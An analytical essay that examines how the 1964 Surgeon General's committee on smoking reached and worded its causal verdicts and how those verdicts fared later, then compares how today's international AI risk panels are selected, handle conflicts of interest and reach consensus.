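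Some critics believed that lung cancer had always been common and that doctors had learned to recognise it, or that more people were living long enough to get it. Ageing cannot explain the increase, because the death rate had risen among people of the same age. Better diagnosis probably accounts for some of it. But Müller had noticed in Cologne that the increase in lung cancer found at autopsy was almost entirely among men, and better diagnosis would presumably have increased the number of cases found in women too. Better diagnosis also does not explain why smokers and non-smokers who died in the same years had such different rates of lung cancer.

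The committee looked at coffee, alcohol, diet and earlier lung infections too. None of them did more than double the risk.

### The argument as a whole

The committee never set out its reasoning as a single argument, but it can be put like this:

1. In every retrospective and prospective study of men that the committee accepted, smokers had more lung cancer than non-smokers.
2. Chance, faulty memory, unrepresentative groups and wrong diagnoses cannot together produce a ratio near 11.
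3. So either smoking leads to lung cancer, or the early stages of the cancer lead to smoking, or some third factor accounts for the link.
4. There is no evidence that the cancer begins before the smoking.
5. A third factor would have to be about 11 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, still more common among heavy smokers and less common among those who quit. It would also have to explain the rapid rise of the disease in many countries.
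6. No such factor exists.
7. Smoke contains substances that cause cancer, and heavy smokers' airways have many patches that look like an early stage of it.
8. Therefore smoking causes lung cancer.

The argument depends most on premise 6, which has the least direct support. The committee could show only that nobody had found such a factor, and a factor nobody has thought of will not appear in any study. Premise 5 makes premise 6 believable, because the factor it describes would be so conspicuous that researchers would probably have noticed it. Without premise 7, the committee would have accepted smoking as the cause only because the alternatives had failed.

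The committee's treatment of other cancers supports this reading. The figures in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* show that 10 of 11 studies linked smoking to bladder cancer, compared with 14 of 17 for cancer of the larynx. The bladder studies were at least as consistent, but the committee called smoking a cause only of laryngeal cancer. The combined mortality ratio was 1.9 for bladder cancer and 5.4 for laryngeal cancer, and bladder cancer had no comparable evidence from human tissue. The same argument would have failed at premise 6 for bladder cancer, because many ordinary third factors could explain a ratio of 1.9.

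## How the verdicts were worded and received, and which held up

LeMaistre and colleagues report that the committee left out many opinions that individual members strongly supported, because all ten members had to accept every conclusion. By late November 1963 the members worried that their summary chapter was too weak, and Bayne-Jones offered to rewrite it around a single overall judgment. At the last meeting, in December, they spent about 20 minutes trying to finish a sentence that called cigarette smoking a health hazard "of sufficient importance to ...". LeMaistre suggested "warrant appropriate remedial action", and the others accepted it because they were too tired to keep looking.

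### The sentence on lung cancer

The committee's main verdict was that cigarette smoking is "causally related to lung cancer in men" and that its effect "far outweighs all other factors". The committee said the data for women "point in the same direction".

The committee used "causally related" to mean that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, but not the only one. Its wording for causal verdicts varied. It called smoking "a significant factor in the causation" of cancer of the larynx, although in its chapter on criteria it had rejected "factor" as too weak.

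The verdict covered only men because none of the prospective studies had tabulated results for women. The committee said only which way the evidence on women leaned. According to the CDC's 2004 review of past wording, the Surgeon General's 1967 report described a causal relationship in women too, and the 1968 report stated it outright.

The phrase about outweighing other factors is harder to interpret. If a man gets lung cancer only because he both smokes and has inherited a susceptibility to smoke's effects, neither cause outweighs the other in his case. The phrase makes more sense as a comparison across the whole population, where removing cigarettes would prevent far more lung cancer than cleaning up city air or nickel refineries. The committee explicitly made this comparison for hazards at work, which it called much less important than smoking "in the general population". A uranium miner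 could still face a greater risk from his job than the average man did from his.

The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health also estimated that average male smokers had about 9 to 10 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at least 20 times. The first figure is slightly below the committee's combined ratio of 10.8. The committee said only that men who smoked pipes or cigars had, as a group, a risk between that of non-smokers and cigarette smokers.

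### The other verdicts

The table compares ten of the committee's judgments with later ones. The 1964 ratios are mortality ratios for cigarette smokers in the prospective studies, and the dates in the last column come mostly from the CDC's review.

| Subject | Verdict in 1964 | Evidence in 1964 | Later Surgeon General's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Causal in men | Ratio 10.8; 1,833 deaths | Confirmed; causal in women too (1968) |
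| Cancer of the larynx | "Significant factor in the causation" in men | Ratio 5.4; 75 deaths; all 10 retrospective studies positive | Causal in both sexes (1980) |
| Chronic bronchitis | Most important cause in the United States | Ratio 6.1, counted together with emphysema | Confirmed (1967) |
| Emphysema | Related, but not shown to be causal | Ratio 6.1, counted together with bronchitis | Most important cause of chronic obstructive lung disease, which includes emphysema (1971) |
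| Coronary disease | "Not clear" that the link is causal | Ratio 1.7; 11,177 deaths | Causal "for the purposes of preventive medicine" (1979); causal without that proviso (2004) |
| Oral cancer, apart from pipe smokers' lip cancer | Suggestive, but no causal verdict | Ratio 4.1 for all oral cancers; 152 deaths | Causal (1979) |
| Cancer of the oesophagus | Associated; data inadequate to judge cause | Ratio 3.4; all 6 retrospective studies positive | Causal (1979) |
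| Bladder cancer | Associated in men; data insufficient to judge cause | Ratio 1.9; 216 deaths | Causal (1990) |
| Stomach cancer | No relationship established | Ratio 1.4; contradictory data | Causal (2004) |
| Tobacco use | Habit, not addiction | No consistent withdrawal syndrome, in the committee's view | Report titled *Nicotine Addiction* (1988) |

Later reports confirmed three of these ten judgments, showed that six were too cautious, and abandoned one. The tally depends on which judgments are counted. Adding low birth weight and peptic ulcer would raise the number that were too cautious, because the committee reported only an association with smoking for each. The 2004 report called smoking a cause of low birth weight, and of ulcers in people infected with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*.

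All the mistakes about disease in the table were failures to call a link causal. The CDC wrote in 2004 that there had never been reason to reverse a causal conclusion in the Surgeon General's reports. This is the government's assessment of its own reports, but the table supports it. The unanimity rule probably contributed to this, because one doubtful member was enough to block a causal verdict.

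Some of the evidence that later showed the committee had been too cautious did not exist in 1963, so the committee had not always misread the evidence it had. Its caution about cirrhosis of the liver also looks wise. Smokers died of cirrhosis at 2.2 times the rate of non-smokers, a higher ratio than for bladder cancer or coronary disease. The committee suspected that alcohol was the reason, since heavy smokers tended to drink heavily too, and it refused to call smoking a cause. Forty years later, cirrhosis was still not on the CDC's list of diseases caused by smoking. If the committee had accepted every ratio near 2 as proof of cause, it would have been right about bladder cancer but probably wrong about cirrhosis.

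The committee's boldest verdict was that the causal relationship of pipe smoking to lip cancer "appears to be established". The prospective studies had no separate figures for lip cancer, and only one retrospective study was large enough to estimate the risk at each site in the mouth. The committee also admitted that the data on oral cancer were inadequate for judging coherence. The 2004 report did not cover pipes, so it neither confirmed nor corrected this verdict.

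The verdict on coronary disease mattered most, because the disease accounted for more of the smokers' excess deaths than any other. The committee gave two different messages about it. It formally concluded that it was "not clear that the association has causal significance". In the summary of principal findings, seven pages earlier, it called the causal role "not proven" but judged it "more prudent from the public health viewpoint" to assume causation than to wait for certainty.

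The committee had a good argument for the second message. Doctors already took measures against high blood pressure, high cholesterol and obesity because they strongly suspected that these caused coronary disease, though nobody had proved it. Requiring more certainty about cigarettes would have been inconsistent. But a hurried reader could have quoted either passage as the committee's opinion. The committee also warned that smokers were more likely to die of emphysema, but in that case it did not advise anyone to assume that smoking was the reason.

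### Habit or addiction

The committee's clearest error was its judgment on whether tobacco use was an addiction or a habit. Missing data only partly explain the error, because the committee also relied on definitions from a World Health Organization committee. Under those definitions, an addict had an overpowering need for a drug, tended to increase the dose, generally became physically dependent on it, and harmed both himself and society. A person with a habit had a desire for the drug but no compulsion to take it, little tendency to increase the dose and no physical dependence, and any harm fell mainly on him.

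The committee placed smokers in the second group, mainly because it thought they had no characteristic withdrawal syndrome. It acknowledged that people who stopped could suffer restlessness, insomnia, anxiety and tremor. But some felt drowsy instead, and reports differed on whether the symptoms lasted days, weeks or months. The committee concluded from this variation that the symptoms were the ordinary emotional effects of losing something one wants. This inference was weak, because people can also differ in how they react to losing a drug they physically depend on.

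The committee also had some contrary evidence. A researcher named Johnston had given smokers nicotine by injection and by mouth. Many said it felt identical to inhaling smoke, and their urge to smoke fell greatly. The committee correctly noted that these experiments had no controls.

Another part of the argument concerned users' personalities more than nicotine. Psychiatrists generally believed that addiction to potent drugs came from serious personality defects. The committee pointed out that hardly anyone would attribute all use of tobacco, coffee, tea or cocoa to such defects. Close to 70 million Americans used tobacco regularly, so the committee was right to find the idea absurd, but it could just as well have concluded that the psychiatrists' theory was wrong.

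The committee warned that calling smoking a habit did not mean that people could easily stop. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, a vice president and counsel of Brown and Williamson, wrote privately that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". C. Everett Koop, the Surgeon General who issued the 1988 report, later regretted that the committee never saw the companies' research. LeMaistre and colleagues quote both men. The research might well have changed the verdict that smoking was a habit, though the committee would also have had to question a definition of addiction that most experts accepted.

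### Which criteria decided the verdicts

The committee set no weights for its five criteria, so the best way to find out how it used them is to compare its verdicts. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a historical study, does this for cancers of the lung, larynx, oesophagus and bladder in the 1964 and 1982 reports, which used the same criteria. It compares six judgments, because cancers of the oesophagus and bladder were judged in both years.

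Its researchers obtained the original papers for the retrospective studies the two reports cited. They left out 7 of 61 because these lacked usable numbers, and pooled the rest for each cancer. They expressed the results as odds ratios, which are the odds of having smoked among patients divided by the odds among people without the disease.

In the table, the 95 percent interval indicates roughly how far chance might have shifted each estimate.

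| Judgment | Pooled odds ratio | 95% interval | Report cited human tissue studies | Called causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, 1964 | 5.43 | 4.82–6.11 | Yes | Yes |
| Larynx, 1964 | 4.52 | 3.69–5.53 | Yes | Yes |
| Oesophagus, 1982 | 3.11 | 2.54–3.81 | Yes | Yes |
| Oesophagus, 1964 | 2.38 | 1.62–3.49 | No | No |
| Bladder, 1964 | 2.28 | 1.79–2.89 | No | No |
| Bladder, 1982 | 2.02 | 1.74–2.34 | No | No |

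Neither report made a causal claim where the pooled odds ratio was below 3.0. The study concludes that strength and coherence mattered most, particularly the parts of coherence that concern dose, biology and general patterns of disease. Consistency mattered less. By 1982, 16 of 18 studies linked smoking to bladder cancer, but that year's report still did not call smoking a cause. Animal experiments hardly mattered, since nobody had tried to produce cancer of the larynx with tobacco smoke when the committee called smoking a cause of it.

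The 1964 report discussed the temporal relationship only for lung cancer. The committee may have thought the order of events too obvious to mention for the other three diseases, but the report did not explain the omission. The study's main criticism is that explicit criteria are less useful when a panel does not show how it applied them.

The figure of 3.0 fits these six judgments, but nobody followed it as a rule, and neither panel calculated pooled odds ratios. The two intervals for the oesophagus overlap, so chance could easily have put the estimates on the other side of 3.0. In 1964, the mortality ratios from the prospective studies were 3.4 for cancer of the oesophagus and 4.1 for cancer of the mouth, yet the committee did not call smoking a cause of either, except that it judged pipe smoking to be a cause of lip cancer.

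It is also hard to tell which kind of evidence was decisive. The three judgments with the highest odds ratios were also the only three with studies of human tissue, and they had the clearest evidence that heavier smokers ran a greater risk. A panel that considered only the tissue studies would have reached the same six verdicts as one that considered only the size of the odds ratios. Later panels judged smoking a cause of coronary disease in 1979 and bladder cancer in 1990, which suggests that they, at least, did not require a large ratio.

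In comparing the two years, the study attributes the new verdict on the oesophagus to evidence that had accumulated by 1982, including tissue from 1,268 men. But the Surgeon General's 1979 report had already called smoking a causal factor in oesophageal cancer, so evidence published after 1979 cannot explain the change.

The 1982 Surgeon General's report was written largely by committed experts. Many of them were doing research on smoking, and Lilienfeld, whom the rule against public positions had kept off the 1964 committee, co-wrote the main chapter on causality. The report still did not call smoking a cause of bladder cancer. Another Surgeon General's report did so eight years later.

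### The four grades of 2004

For forty years, Surgeon General's reports had no standard wording for how certain their conclusions were. The 1971 report called smoking a "likely risk factor" for disease of the arteries outside the heart, and the 1973 report called it a "major risk factor". The 1974 report described "strong associations", and a reader could not tell whether the evidence had weakened or a different author had written the sentence. The 1989 report called smoking "a cause of and the most powerful risk factor" for the disease. The 1982 report called smoking a "contributory factor" in cancer of the pancreas, a term that it said "by no means excludes" a causal role.

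The 2004 report replaced this vocabulary with four grades, modelled on those of the Institute of Medicine and the International Agency for Research on Cancer:

1. The evidence is sufficient to infer a causal relationship.
2. It is suggestive but not sufficient.
3. It is inadequate to infer that a causal relationship is present or absent, because it is sparse, poor or conflicting.
4. It is suggestive of no causal relationship.

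There is no grade for proof that smoking is harmless, because it is extremely hard to prove that something has no effect at all. The second grade is the most useful addition. The CDC noted that scientists often feel uncomfortable with it and treat anything short of proof as inadequate. In 1964 the committee wrote that the data were inadequate or insufficient for a causal verdict on either oesophageal or bladder cancer, although the evidence on oesophageal cancer was stronger. With four grades, it could have graded the two cancers differently.

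The grades were also meant to keep scientific conclusions separate from advice. The CDC gave the 1964 sentence on coronary disease as an example of mixing the two. It wrote that this conclusion would now probably be graded "suggestive", meaning that causation was more likely than not but unproven. Any recommendation would go into a separate section on implications, along with the number of deaths at stake.

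This is clearer, but it works only if people read both the grade and the advice. A doctor who read only the grade "suggestive" might have waited for better evidence, whereas the committee told him in the same sentence not to wait. The grades also standardize the wording but not the threshold, so two panels could still disagree about whether an odds ratio of 2 is sufficient.

### The release and the first weeks

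On Saturday 11 January 1964 the Public Health Service gave reporters copies of the 387-page report in the State Department auditorium. They had 90 minutes to study it before the press conference and could not leave to file their stories until the press conference ended. This made it more likely that the first newspaper accounts would come from people who had looked at the report.

The first question was whether the report represented the official view of the Public Health Service. Terry said it did not, because he and his staff had yet to review it. He evidently expected to accept it, since he sent copies to physicians across the country with a letter of 15 January, which is reproduced in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Landmark 1964 Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health*. He officially accepted the report on 27 January.

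Reporters also asked the members whether they had changed their smoking habits. Seevers still smoked cigars. Fieser recommended pipes but still smoked cigarettes. Schuman said he had not changed his habits because people might think he had prejudged the question. Fieser later lost a lung to cancer and campaigned publicly against smoking.

*Life* magazine's headline was "Verdict on Cigarets: Guilty as Charged". The *Detroit News* announced that the government planned a "legal war" on smoking, although Terry had told reporters that nobody had yet developed any remedies. In a foreword to LeMaistre and colleagues' book, the public health scholar Kenneth Warner writes that cigarette consumption fell 15 percent in three months but only 5 percent over the whole year. Even so, consumption per adult never returned to its 1963 level of 4,345 cigarettes a year.

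Within a few months, some 20 medical, health and community organisations formed a National Interagency Council on Smoking and Health, partly in response to the call for remedial action. But the American Medical Association, which Warner calls "a strange bedfellow of the tobacco industry at that time", refused to endorse the report and pursued a research programme on tobacco with money from the industry.

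### What the companies said in public and in private

The tobacco companies' first public response was surprisingly mild. Little, the scientific director of the industry's research committee, replied that science did not know enough about any suspected factor to judge whether it worked alone or with others, or whether it was "causative". The committee had already agreed that diseases have several causes, so the point about factors working alone or together was no objection. Little did not dispute any particular finding or use the industry's usual phrase "mere statistics". The rest of the industry said nothing for several weeks.

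LeMaistre and colleagues credit this mostly to the quality of the report, which had explicit criteria, many kinds of evidence and tables of data that readers could check. The companies had also helped vet the committee's members, which must have made it awkward to attack them. But LeMaistre and colleagues also suggest that the companies were trying to keep the subject out of the news.

Private documents fit the second explanation better. In the July 1963 memorandum that called nicotine addictive, Yeaman assumed that the committee would blame cigarettes for lung cancer. He wanted the industry either to disprove this, which he thought very unlikely, or to find the harmful substances in smoke and remove them. On 29 January 1964 George Weissman of Philip Morris told his chairman that the public reaction had been less severe than he had feared. He proposed giving smokers "a psychological crutch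 and self-rationale to continue smoking" and seeking a mild federal warning label to head off action by the states. He also appealed to the individual's right to choose. The committee's verdict that smoking was only a habit suited that argument, because an addicted smoker has much less freedom to choose.

LeMaistre and colleagues write that the industry soon resumed its attacks on the science, but that tobacco interests have never challenged the validity of the committee's criteria. Alberg and colleagues contradict the second claim, although Shopland co-wrote both accounts. They report that critics with industry funding were still publicly questioning the causal framework 20 years later.

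### Whether the report ended the scientific debate

LeMaistre and colleagues title their chapter on the aftermath "The Medical Debate Ends", though they begin it more carefully, with "the beginning of the end" for most health professionals. Their main evidence is three surveys of doctors:

- In a 1960 poll, about six in ten doctors believed that smoking caused lung cancer. Of those surveyed, 33 percent thought it definitely did and 31 percent thought it probably did.
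- In 1965 the Public Health Service surveyed health professionals, including more than 5,000 physicians. More than 90 percent associated smoking with lung cancer, chronic bronchitis and emphysema.
- In a 1966 study of members of the California Medical Association, 91.3 percent agreed that smoking was a serious health hazard and 3.1 percent disagreed.

These figures show that few doctors still defended cigarettes, whatever the American Medical Association's official position. They are weaker evidence that the report changed doctors' minds, because the questions differed and opinion had already been moving before 1964. A doctor can associate smoking with a disease without calling it a cause. The 1965 result for emphysema is an example, since the committee itself had found an association there but no proof of causation. Some of the change in opinion also probably came from the Royal College's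 report and newer studies.

The surveys also asked doctors in general rather than the researchers who had argued over causation, and most doctors had never taken part in that argument. To show that it had ended among independent scientists, one would want to know whether any scientists without ties to the industry still rejected the verdict after 1964. LeMaistre and colleagues don't investigate this.

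It would be difficult to judge fairly whether independent scientists agreed. Alberg and colleagues write that the tobacco industry funded both Fisher and Berkson, the best-known critics. If industry funding disqualifies a critic, hardly any prominent opponents remain, and the claim that independent scientists agreed becomes true almost by definition. But a grant does not make an argument wrong, and the committee thought arguments from both men were worth answering.

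The claim is probably still right for lung cancer in men. Later Surgeon General's reports strengthened that verdict, and the companies' lawyer had privately doubted that anyone could overturn it. But the claim is not right for several other diseases. The reports took another 15 years to reach a causal verdict on coronary disease and 26 on bladder cancer, so independent scientists still had plenty to debate.

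## How panels on AI risk are chosen and how they reach findings

Two international groups of experts now report to governments on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), much as the 1964 committee reported on smoking. One writes the International AI Safety Report, whose second full edition came out in February 2026. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first report in July 2026. Both choose people with expertise in AI, and neither excludes those who have taken a public position on its dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known people warning about AI, chairs the first group and co-chairs the second.

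### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It then commissioned Bengio to chair a review of the science, according to *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a UK government web page on the project's advisers and rules. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio says the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the review.

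Yoshua Bengio, Chair of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), has far more power than any member of the 1964 committee had. Under the rules in that report, he decides the scope, chooses the writers and has the final say on wording. The government wrote these rules for the first report, but its web page still pointed to them in July 2025, when work on the second was under way. The second edition gives the Chair "ultimate responsibility" but gives the writing team joint discretion over the content.

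The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 writers besides the Chair. They come mostly from universities, think tanks and research institutes, and none lists an affiliation with a company that builds leading AI models. A press release from the Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, calls the report the work of over 100 expert authors, but most of them advised on or reviewed it.

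Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate one person each. The panel gave only technical feedback. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*, a list from July 2025, names 31 people. More than half of them worked for governments or international bodies, and one was an executive at Sony. The United States had nominated a Commerce Department lawyer but is not among the countries named in the 2026 report.

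Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed a full draft. They could argue for changes, but the writers decided which comments to accept. About 30 civil society organisations also reviewed the draft. Five of these, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment, employed one of the writers, so some of the outside review came from the writers' colleagues.

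The 2024 rules require openness about contributors' interests. The second edition prints their affiliations, which show where they work but not whether they own shares in an AI company or consult for one.

When the government nominees disagree, the rules require the Chair to seek consensus and then decide. A nominee who still objects can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* quotes the first edition's acknowledgement that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The second edition has a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government.

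The AI report makes no policy recommendations, but it comes closer to making them than the 1964 committee did. A third of its main chapters deal with ways of managing risk, while the committee called for remedial action without discussing any remedy.

The secretariat comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British institute studies AI risks itself, so its position is similar to that of the Public Health Service, which staffed the 1964 committee while holding a view of its own. The UK government (2025) says Britain will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home for it.

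### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel by resolution on 26 August 2025 (UN General Assembly, 2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel may not consider military uses of AI, which are a large part of the subject.

The resolution required the Secretary-General to hold an open call and propose 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the autumn of 2025, or about 65 for each place. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. In March the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

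An open call attracts a different kind of person than Hamill's search did in 1962, when he had to persuade some members to serve. People who apply for a panel on AI have usually thought about AI already, and many will have published their views.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them. The resolution doesn't say which interests would disqualify anyone. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists several members who work for companies that develop or sell AI. Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft lab in Kenya, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank.

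The United Nations' scientific panel on AI wrote its first report in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that policymakers may get clear evidence of a danger only when it is too late to act. It also covers the benefits of AI, jobs, human rights, children and the environment. A fuller report is due for a UN meeting in May 2027.

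Ressa told reporters that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The report says there is a "broad consensus" among the members and that none of them is expected to endorse every point.

The panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, but describing a gap and what would close it more or less amounts to a recommendation. The panel's summary calls for "sustained investment in Member State capacity", and The National described the report as urging governments to invest in technical expertise.

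A UN office for digital technology coordinates the secretariat. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or other support. The UN says the findings don't need its approval.

### The three panels compared

| | 1964 committee | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel |
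|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Agencies, health bodies and the tobacco industry compiled a list; Hamill chose ten men, three from outside it | Chair appoints the writers; governments nominate advisers | Open call; Secretary-General proposes 40; General Assembly appoints |
| Veto | Any consulted organisation, without giving a reason | None for outside parties in the 2024 rules | None for a single party |
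| Public positions | Disqualified a candidate | Allowed | Allowed |
| Interests | Report omitted members' funding | Report prints affiliations | Members must disclose interests to the UN |
| Industry role | Nominated and vetoed candidates; submitted research | Reviews the draft | Company employees can be full members |
| Staff | Public Health Service | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN office, with drafters from the UN University |
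| Secrecy | Closed meetings; silence until release | Governments, companies and civil society see a draft | Closed drafting; critics want summaries of the meetings |
| Approval of the text | All ten members | Chair has the final say | "Broad consensus" of the members |

The UN panel could hardly have adopted the 1964 committee's rule of unanimous approval. If each member independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting a finding, all members of a panel of ten would accept it about 60 percent of the time, but all members of a panel of 40 would do so only about 13 percent of the time. Members persuade one another, so the true figures would be higher, but a panel of 40 that required unanimity would still have little to report beyond what everyone already believed.

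Giving every interested party a veto would also work badly now. About ten organisations took part in the 1962 selection. If each had independently struck 2 percent of the nominees, 82 percent would have remained. If 30 governments and 18 companies did the same for an AI panel, only 38 percent would remain, and most of those removed would be people known for something they had said.

The two AI panels are also less independent of each other than their separate sponsors suggest. Besides Bengio, UN panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the AI Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran, another UN panel member, was India's nominee to the report's advisory panel in July 2025. The UN's nominee at that time was Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. If both reports reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent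 opinions would be, as with the American verdicts on smoking before 1962.

### What critics say about the panels

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, questions whether the panel can stay free of the industry's influence. He notes that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. He also reports that governments couldn't agree on detailed procedures and left them out of the resolution, so the panel has to write its own.

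These two problems make each other worse. Four members out of 40 cannot win a vote, but if "broad consensus" is undefined, people outside the panel cannot tell whether four objections are enough to block a finding.

A week after the UN panel's first report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that the report contains no declarations of members' interests and doesn't say how much each donor gave, though they add that this isn't evidence of capture. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, while the IPCC has a standing committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its members' declarations and to adopt rules on when a member must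 step aside.

They make three further complaints:

- The panel's mandate is to document disagreement, but the report presents a smooth consensus.
- The report warns that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, and then relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.
- The report emphasises the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, without explaining how the panel ranked its topics.

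The first complaint seems right to me in substance, though three months was little time for 40 people to write down where they differed.

The third is a milder form of the old worry about committed experts. Even honest experts who have spent years working on a danger tend to think it deserves more pages.

The UN's published answers address only part of this criticism. Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments can filter the text. The UN says that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the resolution includes no step for states to approve a draft. The UN also says that members must disclose their interests. The critics already accept this, but they want the public to see the disclosures.

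The complaint about priorities applies even more to the AI Safety Report, because one person, Bengio, chooses both its scope and its writers. He narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. He said the change followed extensive consultation and would complement the UN panel's work. That division of labour is sensible, but he also co-chairs the UN panel, which is supposed to cover the rest.

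### Whom the public-position rule would exclude

Bengio would be the first person removed from an AI panel under the standard applied to Kraybill, who lost his post in 1962 for a remark about as strong as one Bengio made when the UN report came out. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* quotes Bengio as saying that science could not guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users".

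The rule would also remove Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two senior advisers to the AI Safety Report who have warned that AI could escape human control. On the other side, it would remove Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers. They have argued together that AI is a normal technology and will change society gradually. Yann LeCun, who has dismissed fears of human extinction, could not serve either.

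The rule is also harder to apply to a standing panel. The 1964 committee produced only one report, but the UN panel reports every year, and all 40 members have now put their names to a document that calls the risks considerable. Read strictly, the rule would require the Assembly to replace every member after each report.

Silence would be a poor sign of neutrality in choosing an AI risk panel, as it was in 1962. An engineer who kept quiet because her AI company preferred it would pass a search for public statements, even if she owned a great deal of the company's stock. Anyone who revived the rule of excluding people who had taken a public position would also need to check candidates' finances, which the 1962 organisers apparently did not do.

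One way to soften the rule is to apply it topic by topic. An economist who has published forecasts about AI and jobs has no obvious stake in whether AI helps people make biological weapons, and could judge the evidence on that question as an outsider.

### A panel of respected outsiders

Suppose a government appoints ten people from neighbouring fields, including statisticians, a cryptographer, an air accident investigator and a toxicologist. None has a public position on AI risk or money in the industry. They spend a year on the evidence and sign a report.

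Panel members who are new to AI risk may persuade readers who distrust its best-known experts. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for study panels of the world's science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent. A politician who distrusts Bengio has little reason to change his mind when Bengio signs a second report. He might listen to an accident investigator who had never thought much about AI and came away worried or reassured. Much of the work also needs general skills. Someone trained to spot badly designed tests can often do so without being able to build the system being tested.

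The first of two main objections is that the companies hold much of the technical knowledge and unpublished data, such as results from internal tests and records of how people use their systems. Outsiders might not know what to ask for. This is a serious problem, but choosing insiders doesn't solve it. An employee of Google DeepMind may know about an unpublished result but be unable to share it, and a university expert may never have seen it. Similarly, the 1964 committee never saw the tobacco companies' research on nicotine. A panel needs a right to see the data, which outsiders could use if they had technical staff to help them.

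The second objection is that AI changes quickly. The UN report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The 1964 committee took 13 months, and at those rates the tasks would become 3.6 to 9.5 times as long in that time. Cigarettes hardly changed during 1963, so the committee's evidence was still current when it reported.

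Experts are not always much faster, though. Planning for the second AI Safety Report began in February 2025, a year before publication. The UN panel took only three months, but critics fault how it handled work that takes time, such as explaining its methods and recording disagreements. Outsiders would probably need longer than experts to reach the same standard, so they are better suited to questions whose answers will last. "Can AI systems recognise when they are being tested?" is a better question for them than "How well does the newest model write code?"

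### Designs in between

A panel on AI risk could separate its judges from its experts. Members who had not taken a position on the question would hear from experts who had. The experts would submit evidence in writing and answer one another's arguments in public. The members would then write the findings, and the experts could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. The 1964 committee came close to this when it questioned Auerbach in Toronto, but it never gave Berkson the same chance.

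Hearings give an advantage to people who argue well. They also push experts into two camps, although an expert can think that AI will be very dangerous in the hands of criminals and still doubt that it will ever escape control. The judges would do better to ask each expert about particular claims than to have two sides debate whether to be alarmed.

Balanced membership is meant to keep the experts on a panel while cancelling out their biases. The AI Safety Report partly does this by including Narayanan and Kapoor alongside Hinton and Russell. The UN's limits on nationality and affiliation balance countries and employers but not opinions, since 40 people from all over the world could still agree with one another about AI. A fair balance of opinion is hard to define. Giving each side equal numbers exaggerates the support for a minority view, but making the numbers proportional requires somebody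 to measure opinion in a field where people disagree about who counts as an expert.

Another option is to separate drafting from political review. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a version of this while governments were still negotiating over the UN panel. In the full text, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an expert committee drafts the annual report, and a separate advisory council reviews it and can add notes. Working groups publish preliminary drafts twice a year, and more often on urgent topics. Separating drafting from review would let objectors state their disagreements without rewriting the science, and readers could see who objected to what.

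The easiest change would be to combine disclosure with limits on drafting. Company employees could submit data, explain it and point out mistakes, but they would not write or approve findings about their own industry. The AI Safety Report already treats companies roughly this way. The UN panel could get most of the benefit by having members step aside on particular topics. Barral, for example, could help assess AI in medicine but leave the meeting when the panel discussed safety tests of Google's models. Publishing the companies' comments, with the writers' replies, would let readers check how much influence the companies had.

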